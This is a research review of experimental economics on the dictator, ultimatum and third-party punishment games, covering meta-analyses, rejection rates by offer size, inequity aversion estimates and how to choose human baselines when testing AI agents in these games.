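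Part of the trouble may be that two very different changes to the game have similar names. An experimenter can let the dictator in an ordinary game take money as well as give it, as List did, or can start the game with the money in the recipient's hands. Grech and colleagues mention "give" and "take" frames among the features Engel coded, but the only such variable in their results is the taking option. The two changes shift behaviour in opposite directions, so a meta-analysis that coded them together could easily find no effect.

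### Games that start with the recipient's money

Flage's meta-analysis covers the version in which the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. It pools 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions. Recipients ended up with 35.5% of the money in these games, compared with 27.5% in ordinary dictator games, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Taking seems to make people more generous in Flage's result and less generous in List's. Both can be true because Flage's games change only who starts with the money, while List's experiment changes the possible results. For example, in an ordinary game with $10, the dictator holds the money and may give away any part of it. In Flage's version, the recipient holds the $10 and the dictator may take any part of it. Either way, the players can end up with any split. In List's experiment, the recipient always left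 with at least $5 when the dictator could only give, but could leave with nothing when the dictator could also take.

Both findings could arise because people think that taking from someone is worse than failing to give to them. In Flage's games, a dictator who wants all the money has to take it, and many stop short. In List's experiment, a dictator who gives nothing has at least declined to take, which makes giving nothing more comfortable. Oleg Korenok, Edward Millner and Laura Razzolini found direct evidence of this attitude in an experiment that Flage describes. Most of their dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with identical possible payoffs, and they would sacrifice a substantial part of their money to avoid taking.

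Flage also mentions that people tend to stick with whatever happens if they do nothing, which in a taking game leaves the money with the recipient. Another explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and giving away their own money feels like a loss, while leaving money with someone else is only a missed gain. Flage found a bigger difference between the two games when participants had earned the money, which fits the loss explanation because people feel more attached to earnings than to a windfall.

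Individual studies have not measured this difference reliably. Flage lists 16 American studies that compared the two games directly. Eight found that recipients ended up with significantly more in the taking game, seven found no significant difference and one found that recipients ended up with significantly less. Most of the 16 had fewer than 150 participants. A study with two separate groups needs about 230 dictators in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so we should expect mixed results even if the effect is the same everywhere.

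### Who is watching

If people give partly to look good, they should give less when nobody can tell what they did. In a double-blind game, neither the recipient nor the experimenter can link a decision to a person. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and her co-authors reported that a double-blind procedure cut giving by about half. For years this was the leading evidence that dictators give to impress the experimenter.

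In a 1996 follow-up paper, Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith explained giving by social distance. They argued that the closer dictators feel to other people, the more their everyday habits of reciprocity influence them, even though nobody in the game can return the favour. In *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, a comment on that paper, Bohnet and Frey accept that social distance matters but dispute that habits of reciprocity are the reason.

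The effect of anonymity on its own has not held up well. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) note in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!* that earlier studies gave mixed results and often changed other things along with anonymity. They changed anonymity in the same way in three of the games most common in research on social preferences, and found no significant effect on generous behaviour in any of them. Engel's dataset, as corrected by Grech and colleagues, also shows little effect. Giving was about 0.6 points higher in double-blind games than in others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The Danish adults gave 29% on average even though they played from home and the experimenters could not identify them.

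Hiding people's names may not be enough, though, because they still know that they are in an experiment. The anthropologists Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested people who didn't know. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man gave a stranger some casino chips, saying that he was leaving town and had no time to cash them, while another man waited nearby. Some of the strangers were also told that they could share the chips with the other man. Nobody gave him any, whether or not they had been told this. Other people, who were told that it was an experiment, shared about as much as dictators do in the laboratory.

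Levitt and List would predict this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictator games measure a general willingness to share windfalls. But handing chips to a stranger at a bus stop is odd, and embarrassment or suspicion could have stopped people who would happily have shared. The recipient also had no obvious need. List notes that people do help strangers in daily life when the situation makes them feel responsible, such as when an elderly woman is trying to cross a road. The street experiment suggests that people rarely feel responsible for a bystander just because they have had some luck. In the laboratory, the experimenter creates a feeling of responsibility by pairing two people and asking one of them to divide the money.

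### Gender and religious priming

Researchers have also used the dictator game to compare groups of people, and the differences between groups are much smaller than the average gift. The difference between men and women is the best studied. Bilén and colleagues analysed individual decisions by 15,016 people from 53 papers. They asked for the data even when the original paper had not looked at gender, which reduces publication bias. Women gave 4 percentage points more than men overall. The gap was 2.3 points when the recipient was an anonymous person and 10.9 points when it was a charity.

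A typical study is unlikely to detect a gap of 2.3 points. Gifts within a typical study have a standard deviation of about 23 points, so the gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Having an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 1,600 men and 1,600 women. Bilén and colleagues calculate that the median study of the standard game had 9% power, hardly better than the 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. In a study with 64 men and 64 women, the observed gap would have to be at least 8 points to reach statistical significance, more than three times the true gap.

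The true gap also varies from place to place. Bilén and colleagues estimate that its standard deviation between conditions is 3.3 points in the standard game, which gives a prediction interval of roughly −4 to 9 points. Even a new sample large enough to make sampling error negligible could quite easily show men giving more than women. When the recipient is a charity, the interval is about −2 to 23 points, so women will probably give more, but how much more is hard to predict. AI testers who ask a model to play as a man and then as a woman therefore have no single human gap to compare its answers with.

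Narrower claims about gender have replicated less well. Subhasish Chowdhury and his co-authors reported in 2017 that female dictators left recipients more in a taking game than in a giving game, but male dictators did not. Von Blanckenburg, Tebbe and Iseke repeated the experiment with German students in *Giving and taking in dictator games* (2023) and did not find that pattern.

Religious priming has a similar history. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported that, among 50 participants, those who had just unscrambled sentences containing religious words gave more than twice as much as those who had not. Gomes and McCullough later ran a larger, preregistered replication and found no effect. The dictator game's reputation for being simple and reliable applies to the average gift over many studies. It does not extend to differences between two small groups, such as the gender and priming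 results.

### What would settle the question

The taking experiments rule out the simplest theory, that dictators give because they have fixed preferences about final payoffs. They don't show that giving depends entirely on the options offered, because a third of the Danish dictators and nearly two-thirds of the Botswanan ones still gave when they could have taken everything. If these people had given only to avoid the meanest choice, most of them could have given and taken nothing and still looked decent.

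Researchers could start by repeating the Botswanan comparison on a much larger scale. Its most revealing result was that the number of dictators who gave nothing rose from 4 to about 14 of 53. If the true rise is half as large, a study needs about 280 dictators in each condition for a 90% chance of detecting it. Using the same instructions in several countries would also show whether the size of the effect varies as much as the four results so far suggest. If the rise disappears, theories based on payoffs would become somewhat more plausible again, and the fall in giving would have to come from people who wanted to take.

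A second kind of experiment would measure the social norm separately from giving. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber have shown that people judge taking to be less acceptable than not giving, even when the payoffs are the same. Researchers could ask one group how acceptable it is to give nothing, with and without a taking option, and have another group play the game. If List is right, giving nothing should seem more acceptable when taking is possible, and gifts should fall most in the places where the ratings change most. If giving falls sharply but the ratings don't change, people are probably reacting to something other than a norm.

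How the recipient came to be in the game may also matter. In an ordinary dictator game the recipient has no choice about taking part, and the dictator may feel some duty towards a person the experimenter has put at their mercy. One experiment compared recipients who were chosen at random with recipients who chose to enter. In its preliminary results, letting dictators take money had the usual effect when recipients were chosen at random, but almost no effect when they chose to enter. If these results hold, List's effect depends on how the recipient entered the game as well as on what the dictator may do.

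The experiment that would best test whether the dictator game measures generosity is also the hardest to run. People who didn't know they were in a study would play both versions, one where they could only share a windfall and one where they could also take something, with a recipient whose need was visible. Winking and Mizer found that people who didn't know they were in a study gave nothing, so the experiment would have to use a situation where unobserved people do give, such as a collection box or a lost wallet. If the option to take reduced giving there too, the effect would be part of ordinary moral behaviour, but if it reduced giving only in the laboratory, the effect would mostly be a reaction to being handed money and asked to share it.

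## How often people reject low ultimatum offers

Experiments repeatedly find that people in the ultimatum game nearly always accept an even split and often reject a quarter of the money or less. The overall rejection rate, the figure people usually quote, varies widely between experiments, partly because it depends on how much the proposers offer. Proposers offer more than people give in the dictator game, probably in part because the other player can refuse.

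### From 21 pairs to a pooled average

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, in which 21 pairs divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the main results. Proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of the 21 offered an even split. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

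*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) puts the rejection rate in the first round at 9.5%, or two of 21 responders. One of them turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. With only 21 pairs, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 30% in the first round and from 8% to 47% a week later. The experiment showed that some people refuse free money, but it was too small to show how many.

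Oosterbeek and his co-authors pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. They included only games played for real money and excluded those that limited proposers to a few possible splits. They found the familiar averages, with proposers offering 40% of the money and responders rejecting 16% of offers. Across the experiments, average offers ranged from 26% to 58% and rejection rates from zero to 40%.

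Some of that range is chance, because the typical experiment had only about 32 pairs. If the true rejection rate were 16% everywhere, the rates observed in experiments of that size would still have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was between 10 and 11 points, which implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. On that crude estimate, the true rate in a new experiment would usually be between zero and about a third.

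Oosterbeek and colleagues could explain about a third of the variation in rejection rates. Rates were about half a percentage point lower for each extra percentage point in the average offer, and they were also lower when there was more money to divide. The strategy method, which in these experiments meant that responders named the lowest offer they would accept before they saw one, made the biggest difference. It raised the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points after allowing for the size of the offers. Güth and Reinhard Tietz had suggested that this method makes people think harder about fairness.

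Many AI testers ask a language model for its minimum acceptable offer because that is the quickest way to run the game. This is the strategy method, though they don't call it that. The human baseline needs to come from people who were asked the same question. A model that seems stubborn compared with people who responded to actual offers may be typical of people who stated a minimum.

Oosterbeek and his co-authors could not work out from the pooled data how often people reject an offer of 20% or 30%, because most papers report only the average offer and the overall rejection rate. That calculation needs a much larger set of individual decisions.

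### Ten thousand classroom bargains

The largest such set comes from MobLab, an online platform that economics instructors use to run experiments with their students. *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers every ultimatum session run on the platform from April 2013 to November 2017, a total of 10,507 offers and responses from ten countries or regions. The study was first published in 2020, and Colin Camerer is a co-author. The software assigned roles at random. Proposers set an offer with a slider, usually out of 100 units, and responders clicked to accept or reject it.

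This design avoids two problems with pooling published papers. Everyone used the same screens, so differences in instructions can't explain differences in results. The researchers also analysed all the sessions, including those with unremarkable results, so publication bias could not affect the sample. However, most of the students played for no money, and all of them were taking a course, often in economics.

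The average offer was 36.8 out of 100, a little below the pooled laboratory figure. But students rejected 36% of offers, more than twice the 16% in the laboratory experiments. Several features of the classroom could explain this. An unusual number of proposers offered nothing, which did not happen in an earlier four-country laboratory study by Alvin Roth and his co-authors. About half of the decisions came from pairs who played several rounds together, so rejecting an offer could bring a better one in the next round. The units were also imaginary, so students lost no real money by turning down an offer of 20.

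A few classes did play for money, and their students accepted 91.7% of 108 offers. That rate is much higher than in the other classes, but this may be partly because the offers averaged 47 and were even splits more than twice as often as elsewhere. The paid decisions also came from experimental or behavioural economics classes at a small liberal arts college in the American South. Lin and colleagues found syllabuses for only 58 of the 490 sessions, so they could not separate the effect of payment from the effect of these particular classes.

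There are enough decisions to plot acceptance against the size of the offer. Acceptance climbs almost steadily as offers rise towards half, then jumps by about 20 percentage points at exactly half, to 94%. The jump was 16 points among pairs who played once and 26 among pairs who played repeatedly. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line cuts these to about 11 and 22 points, but the jump appears in every country in the sample.

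Response times show the same break. In games played once, responders took an average of 7.1 seconds to answer an offer of exactly 50 and 10.7 seconds to answer an offer of 49. People seem to recognise an even split as fair immediately, but need to think about other offers.

The jump between offers of 49 and 50 is not settled, because the evidence for it comes mainly from unpaid students. The four-country laboratory study found a jump of only 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant. In the classes that played for money, nobody made the near-even offers needed to check for it.

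The classroom data give more reason to think that responders in different places behave alike. Real differences between regions accounted for about 87% of the observed variation in average offers, but only about 31% of the variation in acceptance once the researchers controlled for the size of the offer. The 31% figure is imprecise, with an interval from zero to 67%, but it still suggests that the acceptance rate at a given offer generalizes better across regions than the average offer does.

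### Why 16% is the wrong comparison for a low offer

The average human rejection rate of 16% is the wrong baseline for judging how an AI agent responds to low offers, because the people behind that average were mostly responding to much better offers. If an agent refused 50 out of 100 offers of 20% of the money, comparing it with that average would wrongly make it look about three times as harsh as people.

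A fair comparison between AI and people needs human rejection rates for each offer. In an online experiment with real money, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017) found that 39% of responders rejected 50 cents out of $2, an offer of 25% (*Costly Punishment in the Ultimatum Game Evokes Moral Concern*). *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) summarizes earlier surveys as showing that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

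| Offer | People who reject it | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 6% | Lin and colleagues, classrooms |
| Just under 50% | about 26% | Lin and colleagues, classrooms |
| 25% | 39% | Eriksson and colleagues, online, real money |
| 20% or less | more than half | *Social preferences across different populations*, earlier surveys |

If 70 of 100 proposers offer half and 30 offer a quarter, the average offer is 42.5%. Responders reject 6% of the even splits, about 4 offers, and 39% of the low ones, about 12, for a total of 16. The average offer and the overall rejection rate are both close to the pooled averages. If instead 30 proposers offer half and 70 offer a quarter, responders who reject each kind of offer at the same rates as before turn down about 29 of the 100 offers.

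An agent that responds exactly as these people do, but faces only offers of 25%, will reject 39% of them. The agent in the example above, which rejected half of its 20% offers, behaves much as people do. An agent that rejected 16% of its 20% offers would match the well-known average rejection rate but would accept these offers far more often than people do.

The figures in the table come from different groups, so they don't form a single reliable curve. Students playing for nothing probably reject more offers of every size than people playing for money. But the rejection rates for an even split and for an offer of a quarter differ by more than 30 points, much more than the groups could plausibly differ at the even split. If an agent rejects both offers at the same rate, a tester can be fairly confident that it isn't behaving as people do.

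The same rates affect how to interpret an agent's offers. A proposer who offers these responders half of $100 has a 94% chance of keeping $50, worth $47 on average. Offering $25 gives a 61% chance of keeping $75, worth about $46, and offering $49 gives a 74% chance of keeping $51, worth only about $38. A completely selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer an even split, so an even offer is very weak evidence that an agent cares about fairness.

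### Responders with more experience

Most human responders play once or a few times, but a tester may have an AI agent play hundreds of rounds. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly, with a new partner each time. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to reject low ones.

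These changes have opposite effects on the overall rejection rate, which may be why Oosterbeek and his co-authors found no significant effect of experience on it. The overall rate can stay the same while responders become much more selective. A tester who runs many rounds should therefore compare the agent with experienced people at each offer size.

Cooper and Dutcher also found that responders are less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one was larger. For example, they are less likely to accept an offer of 30% after one of 50% than after one of 20%. A language model that keeps earlier rounds in its context could show the same effect or a different one, and starting a fresh conversation for every offer would hide it. Both procedures are acceptable, but they have different human baselines.

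### Measuring the dislike of unequal shares

Researchers can also use rejections to estimate α, which in Fehr and Schmidt's model measures how much a player minds having less than the other player.

A responder offered a share s of the pie would be behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting is worth zero. That gives the rejection rule mentioned earlier:

s < α / (1 + 2α)

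A responder with α = 0.5 rejects offers under 25%. With α = 1 the threshold is 33%, and with α = 4 it is 44%. The threshold stays below 50% for any α, so the model predicts that everyone accepts an even split.

In their original paper, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of zero, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Under that assumption, 70% of responders reject offers below a quarter, 40% reject offers between a quarter and a third, 10% reject offers between a third and 44%, and nobody rejects higher offers. In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, 39% rejected an offer of a quarter, almost exactly the 40% predicted if people accept offers at their threshold. Fehr and Schmidt chose their percentages to fit earlier ultimatum games, though, so the match mainly shows that responders in the newer experiment behaved like those in the earlier games.

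The model poorly predicts how people respond to offers just below half. A responder who rejects 49% but accepts 50% would need an α above 24.5, which means minding each dollar of disadvantage more than losing $24 of their own money. Yet about a quarter of the classroom responders rejected offers just short of half. Lin and his co-authors suggest that people judge a split as either fair or not, which a model cannot capture if it assumes that dislike of inequality increases smoothly.

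*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642). The average β, which measures how much people mind having more, was 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). The formula gives a rejection threshold of 24% of the pie for the average α, and 19% to 28% across its interval. Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of publication bias. Their estimate of α after correcting for it was 0.340, which lowers the threshold to 20%.

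Individual estimates of α range from −0.46 to 4.50. About 40% of them (57 of 145) are zero or negative, meaning that the people in those studies did not mind having less than the other player, or even liked to see the better-off player gain. An AI agent with an α of 0.2 would be well inside the range of human estimates.

Estimates of α also depend heavily on the task. They average 0.63 in games where players affect one another, but only 0.12, with a median slightly below zero, in tasks where one person simply chooses between splits. These averages correspond to rejection thresholds of 28% and 10%. If α measured a fixed dislike of having less than someone else, it should be about the same in both kinds of task. Nunnari and Pozzi take the gap as support for the idea that α in games also includes a response to how the other player has behaved.

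### What a rejection means

Researchers have long described rejection as a way of enforcing fairness, and some call it "altruistic punishment" because the responder gives up money to punish someone who broke a norm. Experiments by Eriksson and his co-authors challenge that description most directly. The researchers asked 400 online participants to imagine that another player had split $100 and offered them $25. Some could accept or reject the offer, while the others could pay their $25 to reduce the other player's payoff by $75. Rejecting the offer and paying for the reduction both leave the two players with nothing.

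When the option was worded as rejecting the offer, 41% chose it, but when it was worded as reducing the other player's payoff, only 20% did. In a second experiment, which used real money and an offer of 50 cents out of $2, the rates were 39% and 24%, respectively. The true gap in the second experiment could be from about 2 to 30 percentage points, but the two results are similar enough to show that the wording matters.

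Participants also chose a reason for their decision. Among those who did not reduce the other player's payoff, 26% in the first experiment and 31% in the second said this was the morally right thing to do. Nobody who accepted an offer in the usual wording gave that reason. People who rejected an offer most often said they wanted to be fair, while people who reduced the payoff most often said they wanted to punish. So rejecting an offer may not feel like punishment to many people who do it.

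The two versions differ in more than moral tone, which weakens the comparison. The instructions for reducing described the $25 as money the participant had already earned, so using it meant giving something up, whereas rejecting an offer means never taking the money. A dislike of losses, rather than moral concern, could therefore explain part of the gap. The reasons people gave support the moral explanation, but people do not always know why they did something.

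Moral wording alone can also change choices. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, gave 567 people a dictator game in which either the dictator or the recipient got 50 cents. When the instructions called the selfish choice "steal", 29.5% gave the money away. When they called the generous choice "boost" and the selfish one "don't boost", 5% did. A separate group rated how right or wrong each label sounded, and these ratings corresponded to the choices. Giving rates under most of the labels in between did not differ significantly from one another, so ordinary variations in wording may matter less than these extremes suggest.

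Replacing a verb in the instructions could easily change a language model's rejection rate, so a test that uses the word "reject" needs human results from experiments that used the same word. Comparing rejection rates with the punishment rates in third-party punishment games would also be a mistake, because participants in those games are normally asked to reduce someone's earnings.

Some people may reject low offers because they are confused, and testers need to account for this. Capraro and Vanzo dropped 22% of their online responses because people failed simple questions about the rules or took part more than once. The classroom data allow a rough estimate of the effect on rejections. In those data, 6% of responders refused an even split, which almost no theory of fairness predicts. If they were clicking at random, about 12% of responders were not paying attention, and inattentive responders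 would add about 6 points to the rejection rate at any offer. That is a small part of the 39% who rejected an offer of a quarter of the money. Confusion should fade with practice, but Cooper and Dutcher found that people reject low offers more often as they gain experience.

Spite is harder to rule out. A responder who likes other people to have less might dislike each dollar the other player gets as much as losing a third of a dollar. This person would reject any offer below 25%, as would a responder in Fehr and Schmidt's model with an α of 0.5. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two from rejections of low offers.

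People who reject low offers because they dislike earning less than others should also be willing to pay to reduce a richer person's earnings when nobody has made them an offer. Estimates of α, the strength of this dislike, from individual choices suggest that most people are not. Responders seem to be punishing the proposer. In 1995 Sally Blount reported that responders reject low offers less often when a computer or a disinterested third party has set them. Cooper and Dutcher found that models in which people return good or bad treatment fit their data best.

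But a wish to punish the proposer can't fully explain rejections either. Toshio Yamagishi and his co-authors changed the game so that a responder who refused lost only their own share, and the proposer kept the rest. Refusing a quarter then leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with three-quarters, which makes the inequality worse without punishing the proposer. Responders still rejected offers fairly often. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) find that personal norms (people's own standards of right and wrong) partly explain behaviour in both this version and the ordinary ultimatum game.

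The table sets out what each explanation predicts in three situations.

| Why people might reject | A computer sets the low offer | Refusing costs only the responder | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike having less than someone else | Reject as often | Accept | Accept |
| They want to punish the proposer | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| They like others to have less | Reject as often | Accept | Accept, unless the spite is extreme |
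| They refuse treatment they think is wrong | Reject less | Reject | Accept |
| They misunderstand the game | Reject as often | Reject as often | Reject as often |
| What experiments have found | Fewer rejections | Rejections still fairly common | About 6% reject |

People may reject low offers because they refuse treatment that seems wrong, which would fit all three findings. This motive can also explain the effect of wording, because someone can think it right to turn down an insulting offer and wrong to take money from another person. But the explanation is loose enough to fit many results, and a mixture of the other motives would fit about as well. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a much wider range of evidence that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference rather than being purely selfish. Rejections are consistent with that conclusion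 but don't show which preference a responder has.

An AI agent may also be repeating what it learned about people from its training text. Changing who sets the offer, or how much the proposer loses if the offer is refused, would therefore be more informative than testing the agent on another hundred ordinary low offers.

### Two experiments that would help

The most useful study would measure rejection rates at fixed offers of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, for real money, in several countries. Estimating a rate near 40% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 responders for each offer, or roughly 1,850 in each country. Low offers are rare, so researchers could show each real one to many responders and pay the proposer and one randomly chosen responder, without deceiving anyone. Half of the responders could answer a single offer while the other half stated the lowest offer they would accept,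 which is the strategy method. This would show whether the method's 13-point effect holds in a direct comparison.

The result would be a prediction interval for the rejection rate at each offer. If the interval for a 20% offer ran from 20% to 80%, testers could rely only on the finding that people reject low offers more often than even splits.

A second study would test the motives by repeating the "reject" and "reduce" versions, but describing the responder's money in both as not yet theirs. If the gap between the versions disappeared, the dislike of losses would explain it. If the gap remained, the moral explanation would be much stronger. The researchers would need about 850 people in each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap half as large as the one found with real money. Adding offers set by a computer, and a version in which refusing costs only the responder, would test all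 the explanations in the table on the same group of people instead of in separate experiments.

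## Whether bystanders pay to punish unfairness

In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can spend money to punish a dictator whose choice doesn't affect the onlooker's earnings. Many researchers treat this spending as cleaner evidence of a fairness norm than rejections of low ultimatum offers, because responders have a personal grievance and onlookers don't.

Bystanders pay to punish unfairness, at least when their only options are to punish or to keep their money. When experimenters add another option, fewer bystanders punish, and researchers disagree about whether the remaining punishment shows any concern for the victim.

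### The Zurich experiments

Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, economists at the University of Zurich, ran the standard version of the game in 2004, with the starting sums and three-to-one punishment rate from the earlier example. The dictator could give 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 points, and a point was worth about 24 US cents. The instructions used the term "deduction points" and never mentioned punishment. Sixty-six students played once, anonymously, in 22 groups of three. Onlookers used the strategy method.

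About 60% of the onlookers paid to punish at every gift below half, though with 22 onlookers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. Onlookers spent an average of 14 points punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which took 42 points from the dictator, and their spending fell steadily to almost zero at an even split. Dictators lost about 8.4 points to punishment for each 10 they held back, so they still ended up with slightly more by being selfish. A dictator who gave nothing finished with about 58 points on average, compared with about 50 for one who gave half.

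The 14 points spent on punishing a dictator who gave nothing are an average over all bystanders, including the 40% who didn't punish. Those who punished must have spent about 23 points on average, nearly half of their 50.

Fehr and Fischbacher ran a companion experiment with 24 onlookers and a different norm. Two players each had 10 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, in which case the experimenters tripled them. When only one player kept their points, 46% of onlookers punished that player. When both kept their points, 21% punished. Between 4% and 8% punished a player who had given their points away, which is a rough measure of how much punishment comes from error or spite.

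A further experiment compared onlookers with victims. Ninety-two students played in pairs, and each recipient got 50 points to spend on punishment. In one condition recipients could punish their own dictator, and in the other, only the dictator of a different pair. For every 10 points a gift fell short of half, victims spent about 4.5 points and onlookers about 2.1. Giving less than half reduced the dictator's earnings when the victim could punish, but not when only an onlooker could. Twenty-six percent of the students never punished as victims, and 39% never punished as onlookers.

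Other laboratories have since found the same behaviour with this kind of design. Onlookers in small-scale societies also punish, although the amount varies widely. In one experiment, the dictator could take the recipient's show-up fee as well as give. Onlookers punished taking more often and more heavily than they punished the most selfish choice in the ordinary game.

### Envy and decisions made in advance

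The onlooker in the Zurich design starts with half as much money as the dictator. An onlooker may therefore punish a dictator who keeps 100 points simply because 100 is more than 50, without any thought for the recipient. Fehr and Schmidt's model allows this. With three players, the model gives each gap half its usual weight. A point of punishment costs the onlooker one point, narrows the gap with the dictator by two and reduces the onlooker's lead over the recipient by one. Punishing is worthwhile if

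α + β/2 > 1

An onlooker with an α of 1 and any positive β would spend 25 points on punishing a dictator who gave nothing, leaving both with 25. Real punishers spent close to that, 23 points. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have an α of 1 or more, so their model predicts too few punishers but roughly the right spending by each. The Zurich result could therefore come from people who mostly dislike being behind.

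Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, raised this objection and added one about the strategy method. People are often poor at predicting their own feelings. In a study they cite, people expected to be very upset by a racist remark, but those who heard one were relatively indifferent. An onlooker who imagines a selfish dictator may likewise predict more anger, and promise more punishment, than a real one would provoke.

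Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand tested both objections by varying two features of the standard game separately. They recruited participants online, including 323 onlookers who passed a test of the rules. The dictator had 50 cents and could give the recipient either 25 cents or nothing. Half of the onlookers got 25 cents, so a selfish dictator had more than they did, and half got 50 cents, so nobody had more than they did. Separately, half responded to a real decision and half used the strategy method. All could spend up to 10 cents on punishment, again at three to one.

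| Onlooker's money | Spent on a selfish dictator, real decision | Spent on a selfish dictator, strategy method |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents (less than the dictator) | 2.33 cents | 2.32 cents |
| 50 cents (same as the dictator) | 1.63 cents | 1.94 cents |

Neither change had a statistically significant effect. Onlookers spent an average of 2.08 cents on punishing selfish dictators and 0.21 cents on punishing fair ones. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts no punishment from onlookers with 50 cents, because punishing would put them ahead of the dictator at their own expense. These onlookers punished anyway, so envy can't be the whole explanation.

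Having less money than the dictator could still be part of why bystanders punish. Its estimated effect on punishment was half a cent, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.4 cents. The top of that range would be a large effect beside average punishment of about 2 cents. The result for the strategy method is even less conclusive, since the method may have raised punishment by as much as a cent or lowered it by almost as much.

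A second experiment by the same researchers, with 153 onlookers, showed less sign that envy drives punishment. The onlooker and dictator started with a dollar each in one group and 50 cents each in another. In a third, the dictator started with a dollar and the onlooker with 50 cents. Onlookers in these groups spent 3.67, 3.46 and 2.70 cents to punish a dictator who gave nothing. The third group, the only one with a reason for envy, spent the least, although the differences could have been due to chance.

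These experiments replicate the Zurich finding, but with less punishment. The published results give average spending, not the share of onlookers who punished, but that share can be bounded. In the first experiment, onlookers spent 2.08 cents on average. Among those who punished, 44% spent the full 10 cents and the rest spent at least 1 cent, so punishers spent at least about 5 cents each on average. At most about 40% of onlookers can therefore have punished, and the share would be about 20% if every punisher had spent the maximum. Both figures are well below Zurich's 60%, though the stakes and participants also differed.

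As in the Zurich game, the onlookers in the study by Jordan and her co-authors could only keep their money or pay to punish.

### Giving onlookers something else to do

Participants told to watch a division of money and then decide how many deduction points to assign may well conclude that the experimenters expect some punishment, which is a demand effect. Pedersen and colleagues add that mistakes can only increase the measured punishment, because nobody can punish less than zero. A careless onlooker who clicks at random is recorded as punishing. The strategy method may strengthen the demand effect, because it shows onlookers a series of gifts that differ only in how unfair they are, which hints that their answers should differ too.

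Pedersen and colleagues designed a game without these features for 315 students at the University of Miami. In the first round, a dictator, a recipient and a witness each had $5, and the dictator could give money to the recipient or take money from them. The student was either the recipient or the witness. The dictator was actually a computer program that took either $4 or nothing.

In the second round, the student became the dictator and the previous dictator became the recipient, each with a new $5. The student could give the recipient money, do nothing, or pay to remove some of the recipient's money. Removing $4 cost $1, which is cheaper than the usual rate of $3 for $1. The victim from the first round was absent and would not see what the student did.

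Thirteen (21%) of the 61 students who had lost $4 to the dictator removed at least $4 from the dictator, enough to cancel the unfair gain. Two (3%) of the 65 students who had only watched did the same. Nobody did in the groups that had met a fair dictator. The median amount that witnesses gave or removed did not differ significantly from zero.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that people do not impose meaningful punishment on behalf of strangers in these conditions. That seems right for heavy punishment, but lighter punishment was more common. Eleven of the 65 witnesses (17%) paid to reduce the unfair dictator's money, and the true rate could be between about 10% and 28%. That whole range is far below 60%, but it overlaps with the rates consistent with the online experiments.

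| Experiment | Onlookers | What else they could do with the money | Share who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, selfish dictator | 22 | Keep it | about 60% |
| Zurich, player who exploited a cooperative partner | 24 | Keep it | 46% |
| Jordan and co-authors, selfish dictator | 323 in all | Keep it | between about 20% and 40% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, dictator who took $4 | 65 | Keep it or give it to the dictator | 17% |

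The extra option can't be credited with all of the difference between the top and bottom rows. The Miami game removed the strategy method, the audience and the single-purpose role at the same time, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. It also moved punishment to a new round, against a person with a new $5, after the first round's earnings were secure, so some witnesses may have thought the matter was closed. Victims still punished after the same delay, so delay alone can't explain the gap between victims and witnesses, but it could have mattered more to people who were less angry to begin with.

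An earlier experiment by Johan Almenberg and his co-authors changed less. It kept the standard game, including the strategy method, but let onlookers reward the dictator as well as punish. When dictators gave nothing out of $10, the onlookers still punished a little on average. This average may hide how much some onlookers punished, because rewards from others offset it. Pedersen and colleagues object that these onlookers knew they might not be paired with anyone, in which case they would keep all their money.

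The Miami researchers also described their game to other people and asked how they would behave as witnesses. In an online sample, 16% said they would remove at least $4, as did 6% in a student sample, compared with 3% of real witnesses. People who imagined watching an unfair dictator also predicted much more anger than real witnesses reported. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the strategy method inflates punishment in the same way. But onlookers using the strategy method commit real money, unlike people imagining the game, and the online experiments found no sign that the method inflated punishment when money was at stake.

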